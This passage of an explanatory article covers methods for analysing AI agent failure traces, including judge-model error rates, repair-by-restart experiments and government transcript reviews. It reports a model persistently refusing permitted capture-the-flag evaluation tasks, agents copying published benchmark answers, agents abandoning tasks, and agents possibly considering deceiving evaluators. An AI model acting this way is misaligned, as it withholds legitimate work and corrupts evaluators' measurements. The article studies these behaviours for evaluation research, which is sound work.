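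The judge's specificity works out to about 0.97. For every 100 true cases, it finds 77 and misses 23. Since 83.3% of the labels it applies are correct, those 77 correct labels come with about 15.4 false ones, for a total of about 38.4 mistakes. An accuracy of 0.94 means 60 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, so about 156 of the 1,000 decisions must involve true cases. About 24 of the other 844 are false alarms, which leaves 820 correct, and 820 ÷ 844 is about 0.97.

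If this judge finds an error in 10% of traces, the corrected rate is:

(0.10 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.77 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.74 = 9.5%

The missed cases and false alarms nearly cancel out. If the judge finds an error in 3% of traces, the corrected rate is about zero, because false alarms alone would produce that many labels. An observed rate below 3% would give a negative corrected rate, a sign that at least one of the judge's error rates is wrong for that label. The formula doesn't work on MAST's published percentages because they are shares of all labels assigned, not of traces.

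The calculation assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every label, because the MAST figures combine all 14. This is unlikely to be true. The Harbor judge applied *unverified claim* about a tenth as often as it should have, while it did well on other categories. Small differences matter a great deal for rare errors:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate if the judge reports 10% | Corrected rate if it reports 3% |
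|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 0.97 | 9.5% | 0% |
| 0.77 | 0.99 | 11.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.40 | 0.97 | 18.9% | 0% |

The MAST data are too limited to show which row applies to a given label. The human agreement studies produced only 21 labelled traces, and the judge was tested on a held-out subset of them. Even all 21 would give only 294 decisions and about 46 true cases, or roughly three per label. To correct the rate for one label, an evaluator needs dozens of true cases of that label. The judge's error rates may also differ between the models under test, in which case each model needs its own correction.

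### Combining a small human sample with many model labels

Newer methods avoid carrying error rates over from one set of traces to another. In prediction-powered inference, which the statistician Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, the judge labels the whole collection and people label a random sample of it. The sample shows how far off the judge is on average, and the evaluator adjusts the overall rate by that amount:

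estimated rate = judge's rate on all traces + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge applies a label to 10% of 10,000 traces. In a random sample of 200, people apply it to 18 traces (9%) and the judge applies it to 22 (11%). The estimated rate is 10% + (9% − 11%) = 8%. If people and the judge both applied the label to 16 of the same traces, they disagree on eight, and the standard error of the estimate is about 1.4 percentage points. The human labels alone would give a standard error of 2.0 points. Using the judge's labels therefore makes the estimate about as precise as one based on 400 human-labelled traces alone.

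The saving depends on how good the judge is. People and the original Collapse judge disagreed on 70 of 142 answers. At that rate, the adjustment would add enough noise to make the estimate less precise than one from the human labels alone. Later versions of the method prevent this by giving the judge's labels less weight when they predict the human labels poorly. In every version, the sample has to be random, and people must label it without seeing the judge's labels. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so it can't correct errors caused by a vague manual.

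For a rare error, the evaluator can use the judge's labels as strata, sampling separately from the traces that it labelled and those that it did not. Suppose the judge applies a label to 300 of 10,000 traces. Reviewers read 100 of the 300 and confirm 60, then read 100 of the other 9,700 and find one missed case:

estimated rate = (0.03 × 60%) + (0.97 × 1%) = 2.8%

That single missed case contributes about a third of the estimate. With no missed cases the estimate would be 1.8%, and with three it would be 4.7%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the traces that the judge has not flagged, even though it is natural to spend most of the reviewers' time on the flagged ones.

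### People first, a model's draft, or models alone

In the Collapse and Harbor studies, people labelled traces without seeing the judge's labels. This is the slowest way to use a judge, but the only one that directly shows what the judge misses and how well people agree without its help.

People can review many more traces if a model labels them first. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 traces, with more than 63,000 steps in total, from coding agents that work through a computer's command line. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each trace with supporting evidence, and two people then read the complete trace, checked the evidence and decided on the final labels. The labels included the step where the decisive error occurred and the step after which the agent never recovered. Agreement between the two annotators, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94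 depending on the label.

Those figures are high for such difficult judgments, but like the MedPRMBench physicians, the two annotators saw the same proposed labels, so a mistake that both accept counts as agreement. Suppose the proposed labels give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question for 20% of traces, and each annotator independently corrects half of these mistakes. Each annotator ends up with 10% wrong labels. They agree on half of the traces that were originally mislabeled and on all the others, so their overall agreement is 90%. If the true answers are evenly split between yes and no, kappa is 0.80. Without the shared proposed labels, two annotators who each got 10% wrong independently would be just as accurate, but they would agree on 82% of traces and have a kappa of 0.64.

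Zhao and colleagues' annotators may have corrected nearly all the mistakes in the model's draft labels, in which case their agreement would be about as informative as it seems. Evaluators can test how well their own annotators correct drafts by planting mistakes. If a coordinator changes 50 draft labels to plausible wrong ones and the annotators correct only 35, they are probably missing about 30% of the model's own mistakes too. The published figure for the manual's reliability should be the annotators' agreement on a random tenth of the traces, which they label without seeing a draft.

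Another approach is to have people label only the traces on which models disagree. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to name the step that had caused each of 1,496 failures. At least two models agreed in 1,112 cases, and the team accepted their answer. People decided the other 384.

This uses the reviewers' time where the models are least certain, but it leaves the 1,112 agreed labels unchecked, and models can share a mistake. Models also find the task hard. Three other models, each given the whole trace at once, chose the step that human experts had identified as decisive in only 3% to 27% of cases. Those models did not label the new collection, and an answer shared by two or three models is more likely to be right than one model's answer. A system that Jin and colleagues trained on the labels matched the experts' step in 45% of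 cases on one set of failures and 33% on another, better than any other method they compared. This is indirect evidence that the labels must carry some real information, but a review of 100 randomly chosen agreed cases would have shown how much.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a model for all the labelling. A separate instance of Claude read each of 95 failed runs and filled in 38 fields, including where the first fault occurred and whether the trace contained evidence against it. The team does not report how often human reviewers agreed with Claude on these fields. For 88 of the runs, it compared where Claude placed the first fault with a decisive step that people had labelled in an earlier study. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of those runs.

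Part of that agreement is chance. One group of runs had a median length of nine steps, and two steps picked at random from a nine-step run would be within one step of each other about 31% of the time. Agreement in that group was 66%. In the group of longer runs, with a median of 33 steps, agreement was 45%, but random picks would be that close only about 9% of the time. Claude was clearly finding something related to the human labels. Its labels need not match them exactly, because an error can begin before the step at which correcting it would have saved the run. However, this comparison tests only one of the 38 fields. The paper's most striking result is that 72% of the failed runs already contained evidence against the error, which the agents almost never acted on. This result depends entirely on fields that no person has checked, so for now it is a promising hypothesis.

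The same study also produced a result that doesn't depend on trusting the judge. While labelling, Claude repeatedly found runs in which the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge and the surrounding software had then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The team searched the text of all 184 original traces for this crash and found it in 26 of the 58 runs from one system. In 25 of these, the software had supplied the final answer, but human labellers had earlier blamed one of the agents for the failure. Once a model's reading has suggested a category like this, an evaluator can apply the label without a judge if a text search can define it as exactly.

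## Testing whether the categories are useful

Reviewers can agree on a label that isn't useful. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaMAST, a program that writes a failure taxonomy for an agent system from that system's own traces. Before anyone uses the taxonomy, four judge models must agree when applying its broad categories, with an average kappa of at least 0.75. The researchers point out that this check shows only that annotators can apply the labels consistently, not that the labels are correct.

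An evaluator can test a label's usefulness in four ways, and each needs its own comparison.

| Test | What the evaluator checks | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The label predicts something that reviewers did not use to assign it | The same prediction without the label |
| Repair | A change aimed at the labelled failure makes that failure rarer | As many new attempts without the change |
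| Location | Correcting the labelled step changes the outcome | A restart from the same step without the correction |
| Transfer | Another team can apply the label to systems its creators never saw | Agreement among the new reviewers, and the share of failures that fit no label |

A label used only for counting doesn't need the repair and location tests, but an engineer who plans to change an agent because of a label should want both.

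### Predicting something new

A test of how well a label predicts an outcome can easily be circular. Li and colleagues looked at 50 GitHub failures that arose while an agent was carrying out an action, and found a visible fix for 17. Developers had fixed all ten failures labelled as external without changing the agent, and had fixed four of the seven labelled as the agent's own by changing it. These results may overstate how well the labels predict fixes, because the records could include the fix and the annotators may have used it to choose the label.

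The data from *Repair or Resample?* allow a cleaner test. Three multi-agent systems each attempted 200 web tasks, and 536 of the 600 attempts failed. Annotators gave each failure a primary category based on its original trace, and the researchers reran each failed task up to three times. If the categories mark different kinds of failure, some kinds should recover more often than others. Recovery ranged from 3 of 69 failures (4.35%) for repeated or stalled progress to 12 of 125 (9.60%) for violating a task constraint. Differences of that size would arise about two times in five if the category had no effect on recovery. With only 37 recoveries in all, the test could have missed a modest effect.

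AdaMAST reports a more encouraging result for labels taken together. On 17 programming tasks that an agent had attempted five times with mixed success, a judge assigned a median of three labels to successful attempts and four to failed ones. Choosing the attempt with the fewest labels would give a success rate of 67%, compared with 58% for choosing at random. The gain is about one and a half tasks out of 17, and the result doesn't show which labels distinguish successful attempts from failed ones.

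### Repair or luck

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 30% of the time. An engineer takes one of its failures, changes the prompt, and runs the task up to three times. Even if the change does nothing, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. The engineer therefore needs to rerun the unchanged agent to measure how often it succeeds within the same number of attempts.

Successful attempts can also fail by chance when rerun. *Repair or Resample?* reran 54 successful attempts three times each, with the model at temperature 0, a setting meant to reduce randomness. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 original successes failed at least once.

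A rerun can succeed even if the original problem remains. One task was to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years. The agents never obtained the weather records, but on a rerun they gave an answer of 30% based on general historical patterns, and the benchmark counted it as correct.

To test repairs at particular steps, the researchers recorded every response from a model or tool. They could then restart an attempt partway through by replaying the recorded responses up to a chosen step and then running the system live. Three annotators had independently marked the earliest step at which an error was connected to the failure and somebody could have acted on it. All three chose the same step in 73.88% of cases, and at least two did in 95.90%. Their agreement on the primary category had a kappa of 0.62. When the researchers restarted attempts at the annotated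 step without any repair, the same failure recurred 80.78% of the time, compared with 67.97% when they reran the whole task.

They then compared six ways of repairing the 536 failures.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Restart at a suspicious step, with advice on the suspected problem | 1 | 20.15% |
| Run the whole task again | 3 | 6.90% |
| Run it again after asking the system to find its mistakes | 3 | 4.29% |
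| Run it again with comments from a critic agent | 3 | 3.73% |
| Restart at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Restart at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |

Restarting at a suspicious step repaired 108 failures with one attempt each, while plain reruns repaired 37 with up to three attempts each. That gap is too large to be explained by luck. However, fixed rules and a judge model picked the suspicious step by looking for symptoms of the same four categories, without using the human annotations, so the experiment didn't test the annotators' labels. The advice also depended on the category, whereas the restarts at random and last steps included no evidence about symptoms. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of finding the right step from the benefit of the advice.

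A direct test would restart each attempt at the step the annotators marked, under three conditions: with advice for the label they chose, with advice for a different label, and with a general request to be careful. If all three worked equally well, the location would be useful but the label would add nothing.

Cemri and colleagues come closer to testing the content of labels. They had a coding agent, SWE-agent, pause at set points and look for problems in its recent work. On 50 programming tasks, it solved 25 without these pauses, 30 when it reflected in its own words, 34 when it used MAST's list of failures, and 35 when it used a list that AdaMAST had tailored to it. A list of named failures seems to help, though each figure comes from a single run of the 50 tasks. A higher success rate doesn't by itself show that a particular failure became rarer, which is also a limit of MAST's own test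 of rewritten roles on ChatDev.

### Restarting from the right state

*CausalFlow* (2026) defines a successful correction as one that turns a failure into a success when an evaluator replaces a single step and runs everything after it again. One such success could be luck, so it is safer to compare rates over many runs:

effect of correcting a step = success rate with the correction − success rate after a plain restart from the same step

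Shah (2026) takes this approach in *Causal Agent Replay* and warns that an agent usually decides on a harmful action, such as issuing a refund, at a different step from the one that carries it out. Some failures have no single decisive step. In a simulation where two steps together produced the outcome, Shah's method gave them almost equal shares of the credit, 0.44 and 0.45.

The comparison also assumes that the restarted attempt begins in the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this assumption on 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. When tools failed 5% of the time, the restored version behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states. When they failed 20% of the time, it behaved differently in 20. The saved files were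 identical, but they left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Also saving that position removed every difference.

Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another and the final scores never changed, so comparing copies or scores would not have exposed the problem. The experiment used a fixed program instead of a model, so nobody yet knows how much such differences affect real agents. Evaluators can guard against them by comparing an unedited restart with the original run before they test any correction. Outside services are harder to restore. In one restart in *Repair or Resample?*, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered the first time.

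### Faulty steps that lead nowhere

A faulty step in a failed trace is an obvious suspect, but most faulty steps play no part in the answer. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, divided models' written reasoning into short steps and linked each step to the earlier ones it builds on. A judge model marked which steps were wrong in solutions to mathematics and science problems. The researchers then followed the links forward from each faulty step. These are the results for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer:

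| What became of the faulty step | Share of faulty steps |
|---|---|
| It never connected to the final answer | 79.6% |
| It fed into a correct final answer | 6.0% |
| It fed into a wrong final answer | 14.4% |

Many of these errors occur in approaches that the model abandoned. Models also check their work an average of 19.1 times per trace before reaching an answer. If an agent averages all 120 rows, notices the duplicates and starts again, it has made an error, but a reviewer would be wrong to blame that error for a later failure.

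The figures include successful attempts, so the share of errors that led to a wrong answer would be higher among failures alone. The figures also depend on how accurate the links are. Gemini models drew most of the links. On the traces that people had also annotated, the best model scored 0.646 on a scale that penalises both missed and false links, where 1 is perfect. One missed link can disconnect an error from the answer, which would make the 79.6% too high. When the researchers corrected 30 of the automatic annotations by hand, the score was 0.869, though starting from the model's draft may have made them more lenient.

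A link in the text also doesn't show what the model's computation depended on. Lee and colleagues compared their links with a measure of how much the model's predictions for a later step changed when an earlier step was hidden from it. In the case they examined most closely, this measure identified the links little better than guessing that each step depends on the steps just before it.

### How far to trust written reasoning

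Researchers call a model's written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, which it often doesn't. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) looks for signs of unfaithful reasoning in a model's internal states, because the text may omit or distort what influenced the answer. Reviewers have only the text, so they need to know how much they can learn from it.

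In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each step in small Qwen models' solutions to mathematics problems. They stopped the model after every step, let it finish the problem 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They called a step consequential if it clearly changed that rate by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps in the smallest model's solutions were consequential. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error and should check. The first time, the chance of reaching its final answer did not change, but the second time it found a sign error and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

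Judge models could rarely pick out the consequential steps from the text. The best judge scored one-ninth of the maximum that the measurements allowed. Models trained for the task reached about half the achievable score on wrong answers but only 10% to 20% of it on correct ones. The better result on wrong answers is fairly encouraging for the study of failures, although Du and colleagues suspect that part of the advantage comes from wrong answers that appear suddenly in the last step, which are easy to spot. A step without a measured effect may still be necessary. If a model would do the same calculation in every run, writing it down doesn't change the expected result, even though the answer depends on that calculation.

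How closely an answer follows the text also varies with the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted an error in a correct solution and made the model continue from there. Gemma 2 9B then gave a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on knowledge questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems. The planted errors were of different kinds, but difficulty mattered even when the kind stayed the same. On a harder set of arithmetic problems, changed numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases. An evaluator who finds that a label has little effect on easy tasks therefore shouldn't assume the same for hard ones. These are small models, and the percentages may be quite different for the strongest models of late 2026.

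Fluent reasoning can also mislead its readers. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked judge models to assess answers to factual questions. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of them when it saw the answers alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer answers when it saw the reasoning, 18.8% instead of 43.0%. It made fewer mistakes overall but rejected more correct answers.

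An agent's actions are better evidence than its explanations. In the duplicate-rows trace, a reviewer can confirm from the code and its output that step 5 averaged 120 rows, whatever the agent wrote about it. The reviewer can also see the note at step 2, but the note doesn't prove that the information was still affecting the agent's behaviour at step 5. This problem affects the label *unsound reason* most, because the agent's explanation may have had nothing to do with its choice.

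### A repair test for the duplicate-rows label

Suppose an evaluator has 100 failed traces labelled *noted fact not used*, including the duplicate-rows trace that ends in 52. The proposed repair is software that shows the agent its own notes again before each calculation. The evaluator runs each task once more from the start, and also restarts each trace just before the faulty step under three conditions. A coordinator removes any reminders from the new traces so that reviewers can't tell the conditions apart, and the reviewers then look for the error. The counts are invented.

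| Condition | Error appears again | Attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task run again | 45 | 31 |
| Restart, nothing changed | 62 | 25 |
| Restart with a general reminder to be careful | 58 | 27 |
| Restart with the agent's notes repeated | 21 | 55 |

Without the controls, the evaluator would credit the repair with 55 rescued attempts. A plain restart would have rescued 25, so the repair adds about 30 (95% interval roughly 17 to 43). It adds 24 compared with running the whole task again, which needs no diagnosis. Cases of the labelled error also fell from 62 to 21. If the general reminder had worked as well as the notes, the label would have contributed nothing to the repair.

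To decide whether the label deserves its own place in the manual, the evaluator also needs its closest neighbour, *overlooked given information*, which covers facts the agent never stated itself. Suppose that among 100 of those traces the error returns in 60 after a plain restart, in 57 with the agent's notes repeated, and in 24 with the request and tool results repeated. The decision then depends on how the same repairs work for *noted fact not used*:

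| Error returns after a plain restart | With notes repeated | With request and tool results repeated | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 21 | 55 | Keep the label, because the two errors need different repairs |
| 62 | 21 | 23 | Merge the labels, because one repair works for both |
| 62 | 59 | 58 | Drop the label as a guide to repair, unless a better repair turns up |

Dropping a label after a repair fails calls for caution, because the repair may be at fault rather than the label. Even if no repair supports a label, it could still predict which tasks an agent will fail, and would then be worth keeping for that purpose.

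In these restarts, the evaluator already knew which step was about to go wrong. The last test is therefore to leave the repair switched on for new tasks, including ones the agent would have got right without it. Suppose the agent attempts 1,000 new tasks without the repair and again with it. The error clearly becomes less common, falling from 80 attempts to 30. Successes rise from 700 to 735, which could still be chance (95% interval from 4 fewer to 74 more). Repairing an uncommon error can't change the overall success rate much, so the evaluator should count the labelled error as well as the successes.

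### Using the labels on other systems

A label that passes these tests on one system may not suit another. Li and colleagues matched the 65 failure types in their taxonomy of agentic workflows to MAST's 14 modes. They found that 63% of their GitHub failures, and 67% of those from research papers, belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. The most common of these unmatched failures on GitHub come from outside the agent, such as a service that has changed or stopped responding. Every MAST mode matched at least one of their types, but MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents work together. The two taxonomies differ in coverage, and the comparison doesn't show that either is more accurate.

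The exact percentage is uncertain because it isn't always clear whether a failure fits MAST. The team also inspected 50 of the failures one by one and found that 39 did not fit, whereas the matching of types had implied 33. Both methods put most of the 50 outside MAST, but they agreed on only 36 of them (kappa = 0.32).

The team has partly tested whether its own taxonomy transfers. The second annotator's blind check covered the type of failure and three other kinds of label, with kappas from 0.61 to 0.79.

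| What the annotators labelled | 150 GitHub failures | 80 failures from papers |
|---|---|---|
| Source (the agent, its surroundings or both) | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Stage of the work | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Capability involved | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Type of failure | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The researchers also applied the frozen taxonomy to 69 failures from 12 later papers, and all but one fit an existing type. This is good coverage, but general labels make it easier for a new failure to fit. Nobody outside the team has yet applied the taxonomy to a new system, and Li and colleagues say they have not tested whether it improves repairs.

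A new kind of system can change what counts as a failure. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller. MAST treats withholding information from another agent as a failure, which makes sense for a team with a common goal. But a law firm's agent should keep privileged documents from another firm's agent. The researchers defined 20 new failure modes, each based on the interests of the person the agent represents. Reviewers can't identify some of these failures from the messages between agents alone. For example, if an agent reports that a document was "not provided" although another agent has it, reviewers can't tell a mistake from a deception without records of what each agent could access.

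### Comparing rates between papers

These differences make it risky to compare failure rates from different papers, even when the category names match. Li and colleagues applied a single taxonomy to both of their collections. Failures of outside tools and services made up 26.3% of the GitHub records and 2.8% of those from papers, while planning failures made up 0.7% of the GitHub records and 8.1% of those from papers. These gaps may only reflect what each source tends to report, but if two teams had published the figures separately, a reader might have concluded that one team's agents were more than ten times as likely to plan badly.

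The problem gets worse with different taxonomies. When AdaMAST produced taxonomies for six domains, pairs of them shared an average of only 14% of their combined labels. After the researchers grouped the labels into broad families, the overlap rose to 50%. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) similarly reduces more than sixty named categories from 27 papers to six clusters. One cluster includes both inventing a function name and making the wrong number of function calls. The review treats the similarity between different teams' categories as evidence that its clusters are valid. But the clusters are based on the categories' descriptions, and two teams with similar descriptions may still label the same trace differently.

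Papers also divide error counts by different totals, such as failed tasks or all tasks, and the choice can change which agent seems worse at planning. Suppose one agent fails 10% of its tasks and another fails 50%. If planning errors cause 40% of the first agent's failures and 20% of the second's, they cause the first to fail 4% of all its tasks and the second to fail 10%.

Two teams that want to compare their failure rates can each use their own manual to label 100 random traces from the other team, including successes. The results would show which labels correspond and how often, and whether a difference in rates remains when the same people label both sets. Without this exchange, a reader can use another paper's categories as a list of failures to look for, but shouldn't expect its percentages to apply elsewhere.

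## How AI evaluations analyse failures today

Organisations that test AI systems for safety increasingly read traces in addition to reporting scores. Most want to know whether a test worked, and few try to build a taxonomy of reasoning errors, so they often use simpler methods than double coding with a full manual.

### The UK institute's 6,390 transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, sometimes before their release. In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025), the institute studied agents built on nine models from two developers, labelled A and B. The agents attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text (the flag) by solving a computer security problem. Each model attempted each task ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts, many longer than 10,000 words. The newest model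 from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

The researchers wanted to know whether anything other than lack of ability had lowered the scores. They first read a sample of failed transcripts from ten tasks, without a fixed protocol. Next they measured the length and composition of all the transcripts. Finally they searched for specific phrases and had a judge model, GPT-4.1, look for statements such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided".

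The most serious problem, which the first readings revealed and simple counts confirmed, was that one model, B4, kept refusing. About 30% of its transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95% of B4's messages in those transcripts were refusals. B4 usually typed its refusal into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Anyone looking only at the scores would have mistaken these refusals for failures to solve the task.

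Refusals lower a score more when they are concentrated on certain tasks than when they are spread across all of them. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of the attempts it doesn't refuse. With ten attempts at every task and no refusals, it would solve 89% of the tasks at least once. If it refused 30% of attempts at random, it would still solve 78%, because it would make several attempts at almost every task. If it refused every attempt at 30% of the tasks, it would solve only 62%. AISI plotted one attempt by B4 at each of ten tasks that no model had solved, and in seven of those attempts B4 hardly ran any code. This suggests that B4's refusals were concentrated on certain tasks, so they may have lowered its score a lot.

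Other agents started work and then gave up. Three models wrote long messages of resignation, asked the user for help or summarised their progress, and called fewer tools while doing this. The instructions told every agent to call a tool at each turn. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the study, reports that two agents did so less than half the time. Two models from developer A barely used their reasoning mode, although the researchers had set it to "high". Any of these problems could make a model look less capable than it is, and better prompts or settings might fix some of them.

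The evidence for the refusals is strong because it doesn't depend on a judge. The same refusal sentence appears in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of those from another model, B5, and anyone who searched the transcripts would get the same counts. The evidence on giving up is weaker because it relies on GPT-4.1, which read one message at a time and answered yes or no to whether it contained a given statement. The researchers spot-checked some of the positive and negative answers, then treated the results as accurate. They acknowledge that a statistical check would have been better. Even a correct "yes" doesn't show that an agent gave up too soon, because the task may be impossible with the files and tools provided.

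The researchers had tried giving the judge whole transcripts, but it was more reliable with single messages. Judging single messages works for refusals, which fit into one message. It wouldn't work for *noted fact not used*, because a judge given only step 5 of the duplicate-rows trace lacks the fact the agent noted at step 2.

### Three reviewer models and a threshold

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI (2025) built a transcript tool to find agents that cheat on tests, for instance by looking up a published solution. The tool gives three reviewer models the transcript, a task description, and categories and examples specific to the benchmark. Each model lists the categories that apply, with its confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers.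 The tool then combines the three answers, and CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

An average can hide disagreement. Scores of 9, 5 and 1 pass the threshold just as three scores of 5 do, although a person should read the transcript when scores differ that much. Three models can also share a mistake, as two did in the Compositional Collapse study. People therefore need to check some transcripts on each side of the threshold. These checks are manageable because the tool looks for cheating, and a person can often confirm that an agent copied an answer by opening the messages the reviewers cited. CAISI notes that reading transcripts for cheating can also reveal more basic problems with the tools, the tasks or the way a model connects to them. NIST (2025) treats the reliability of such review systems as unfinished work.

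### The seven-step guide

Dubois and colleagues turned this kind of experience into a guide. They come from AISI, CAISI, several universities and research organisations, and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes the practices CAISI contributed to the guide as lessons from its search for cheating. The guide uses "scanner" to mean any automatic method of finding a pattern in logs, from a text search to a judge model. It illustrates the steps by building a scanner for refusals.

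| Step | What evaluators do | The guide's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Decide what question the analysis should answer | Check whether results on a set of hacking tasks are valid |
| 2. Prepare the logs | Put them in a database and deal with incomplete runs | Collect 1,247 complete transcripts from four models |
| 3. Explore | Read samples and try simple searches | Notice agents declining steps as "too dangerous" |
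| 4. Refine the question | Turn it into signals that a log can contain | Ask whether refusals explain the failures |
| 5. Develop a scanner | Write definitions, examples and a prompt | Define four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal |
| 6. Validate it | Compare its labels with people's labels | Compare it with one researcher's labels |
| 7. Use the results | Act on individual cases or analyse the labels statistically | Count refusals for each model |

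Several of Dubois and colleagues' recommendations would strengthen any study of failures. People who check a scanner should not see its labels or know what result the researcher expects, and researchers who check their own scanner should read the cases in random order. One careful person can label an objective feature, such as whether a tool call succeeded, but subjective features need several people. If a scanner reports only the cases it finds, people should also read a sample of the rest to see what it missed. The recommendations also include asking the judge for its explanation before its label and making clear that its job is to grade the transcript, because judges sometimes start doing the agent's task instead.

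The guide recommends sampling both successes and failures, which a blind review needs, but it does not mention hindsight bias or recommend hiding the outcome. It also suggests giving the judge the attempt's original score as context. That is sensible when searching for cheating, because evaluators most want to find shortcuts that earned a pass. But when the judge is labelling errors, the score reveals the outcome, and knowing the outcome changed physicians' judgments of identical care.

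Showing the judge the score can also make a later analysis circular. In step 7, Dubois and colleagues suggest testing whether refusal predicts failure. A judge given a failing score may be more likely to label an ambiguous message a refusal, and the label would then predict failure partly because it was based on the failure. Evaluators can check for this by running the judge on the same transcripts with and without the score.

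The guide uses "validation" mainly to mean agreement between a scanner and human labels, which can't show that the humans' category is sound. It goes further in one suggestion, which is to check whether agents that a scanner labels as "struggling" also make more errors, take longer or call tools at a different rate. It lists as an open question which patterns in a transcript predict outcomes.

The refusal example shows how an apparently objective label becomes subjective. Because refusal is "relatively objective", a single researcher labelled the validation set, and the judge's labels matched the researcher's in 99.0% of cases. The researcher then noticed that some agents had abandoned their tasks as unsolvable, and widened *indirect refusal* to include them. But whether such an agent refused or failed depends on its reasons. The label *stopped early and called the task unsolvable* would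 describe what the transcript shows. The researcher also tested the new definition on the same validation set that had prompted it. The guide names GPT-5 as the judge but gives accuracy figures for Sonnet 4, so the 99.0% is better read as part of an illustration than as evidence of how well judges detect refusals.

### The argument that outcomes are not enough

Kirgis and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the guide, argue that no evaluation of an agent is trustworthy without log analysis. Someone who relies on a benchmark score when deciding to deploy an agent infers that the score reflects the agent's ability, that this ability will be useful in practice, and that the agent will behave safely. Pass-or-fail results can't show whether any of these inferences is correct.

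To find out how these inferences break down, the researchers read hundreds of logs and compared what they saw with reports by AISI, CAISI, METR and others. Among their examples:

- Agents that were supposed to research a question on the web found the benchmark's own data online and copied the answers.
- A scoring bug led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one benchmark, and overly strict limits on numerical answers led them to underestimate Claude Opus 4.5 by 17% on another.
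- About half of the code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, would not have been accepted by the projects' maintainers.
- Customer service agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

These examples show that scores can mislead in each of the three ways, but not how often they do, because the researchers collected known problems rather than sampling evaluations at random.

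In their own case study, the researchers judged 25 of an airline benchmark's 50 tasks to be faulty. In nine tasks the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy, in eight the instructions were ambiguous, and in eight there was a database or grading error. Removing these tasks nearly doubled the agents' average score, which implies that the agents averaged only about 1.6% on them. But removing tasks that nearly every agent fails raises the average even if the tasks are merely hard, and the researchers had begun their search with tasks that agents almost never completed. The size of the correction therefore depends on whether the 25 tasks really were faulty.

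A team at Amazon had checked the same benchmark separately, and Kirgis and colleagues learned of its work only after finishing their own. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks (kappa = 0.64). Both considered 20 tasks faulty. Kirgis and colleagues alone faulted five more, and the Amazon team alone faulted another four. The overlap is good evidence that the benchmark was badly flawed, though the nine disagreements show that careful people can differ on whether a particular task is fair.

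Judge models were less discriminating. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 tasks that the researchers considered faulty, but also flagged 12 others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the 25 and 9 others. The judges may have missed more faulty tasks than these figures show, because the researchers started their manual check from a set of results the judges had produced. It is also unclear whether the judges could see if the benchmark had accepted the agent's answer. According to the main text they could not, but the instructions in the appendix begin by telling them to check that the benchmark had marked the run as a failure.

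Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections to their position, including that evaluators should simply build better benchmarks. They reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The researchers could have found many of the airline benchmark's faults without logs, by comparing each expected answer with the policy, but the logs showed them where to look.

Another objection is that only results matter in the real world, so an agent that succeeds by a shortcut has still succeeded. The researchers respond that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a shortcut may stop working after a small change in the software around the agent. They add that an agent may consider deceiving its evaluators but then answer honestly, producing the same result as an agent that never considered it. Reviewers can use logs to tell these cases apart only if the agent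 wrote the thought down.

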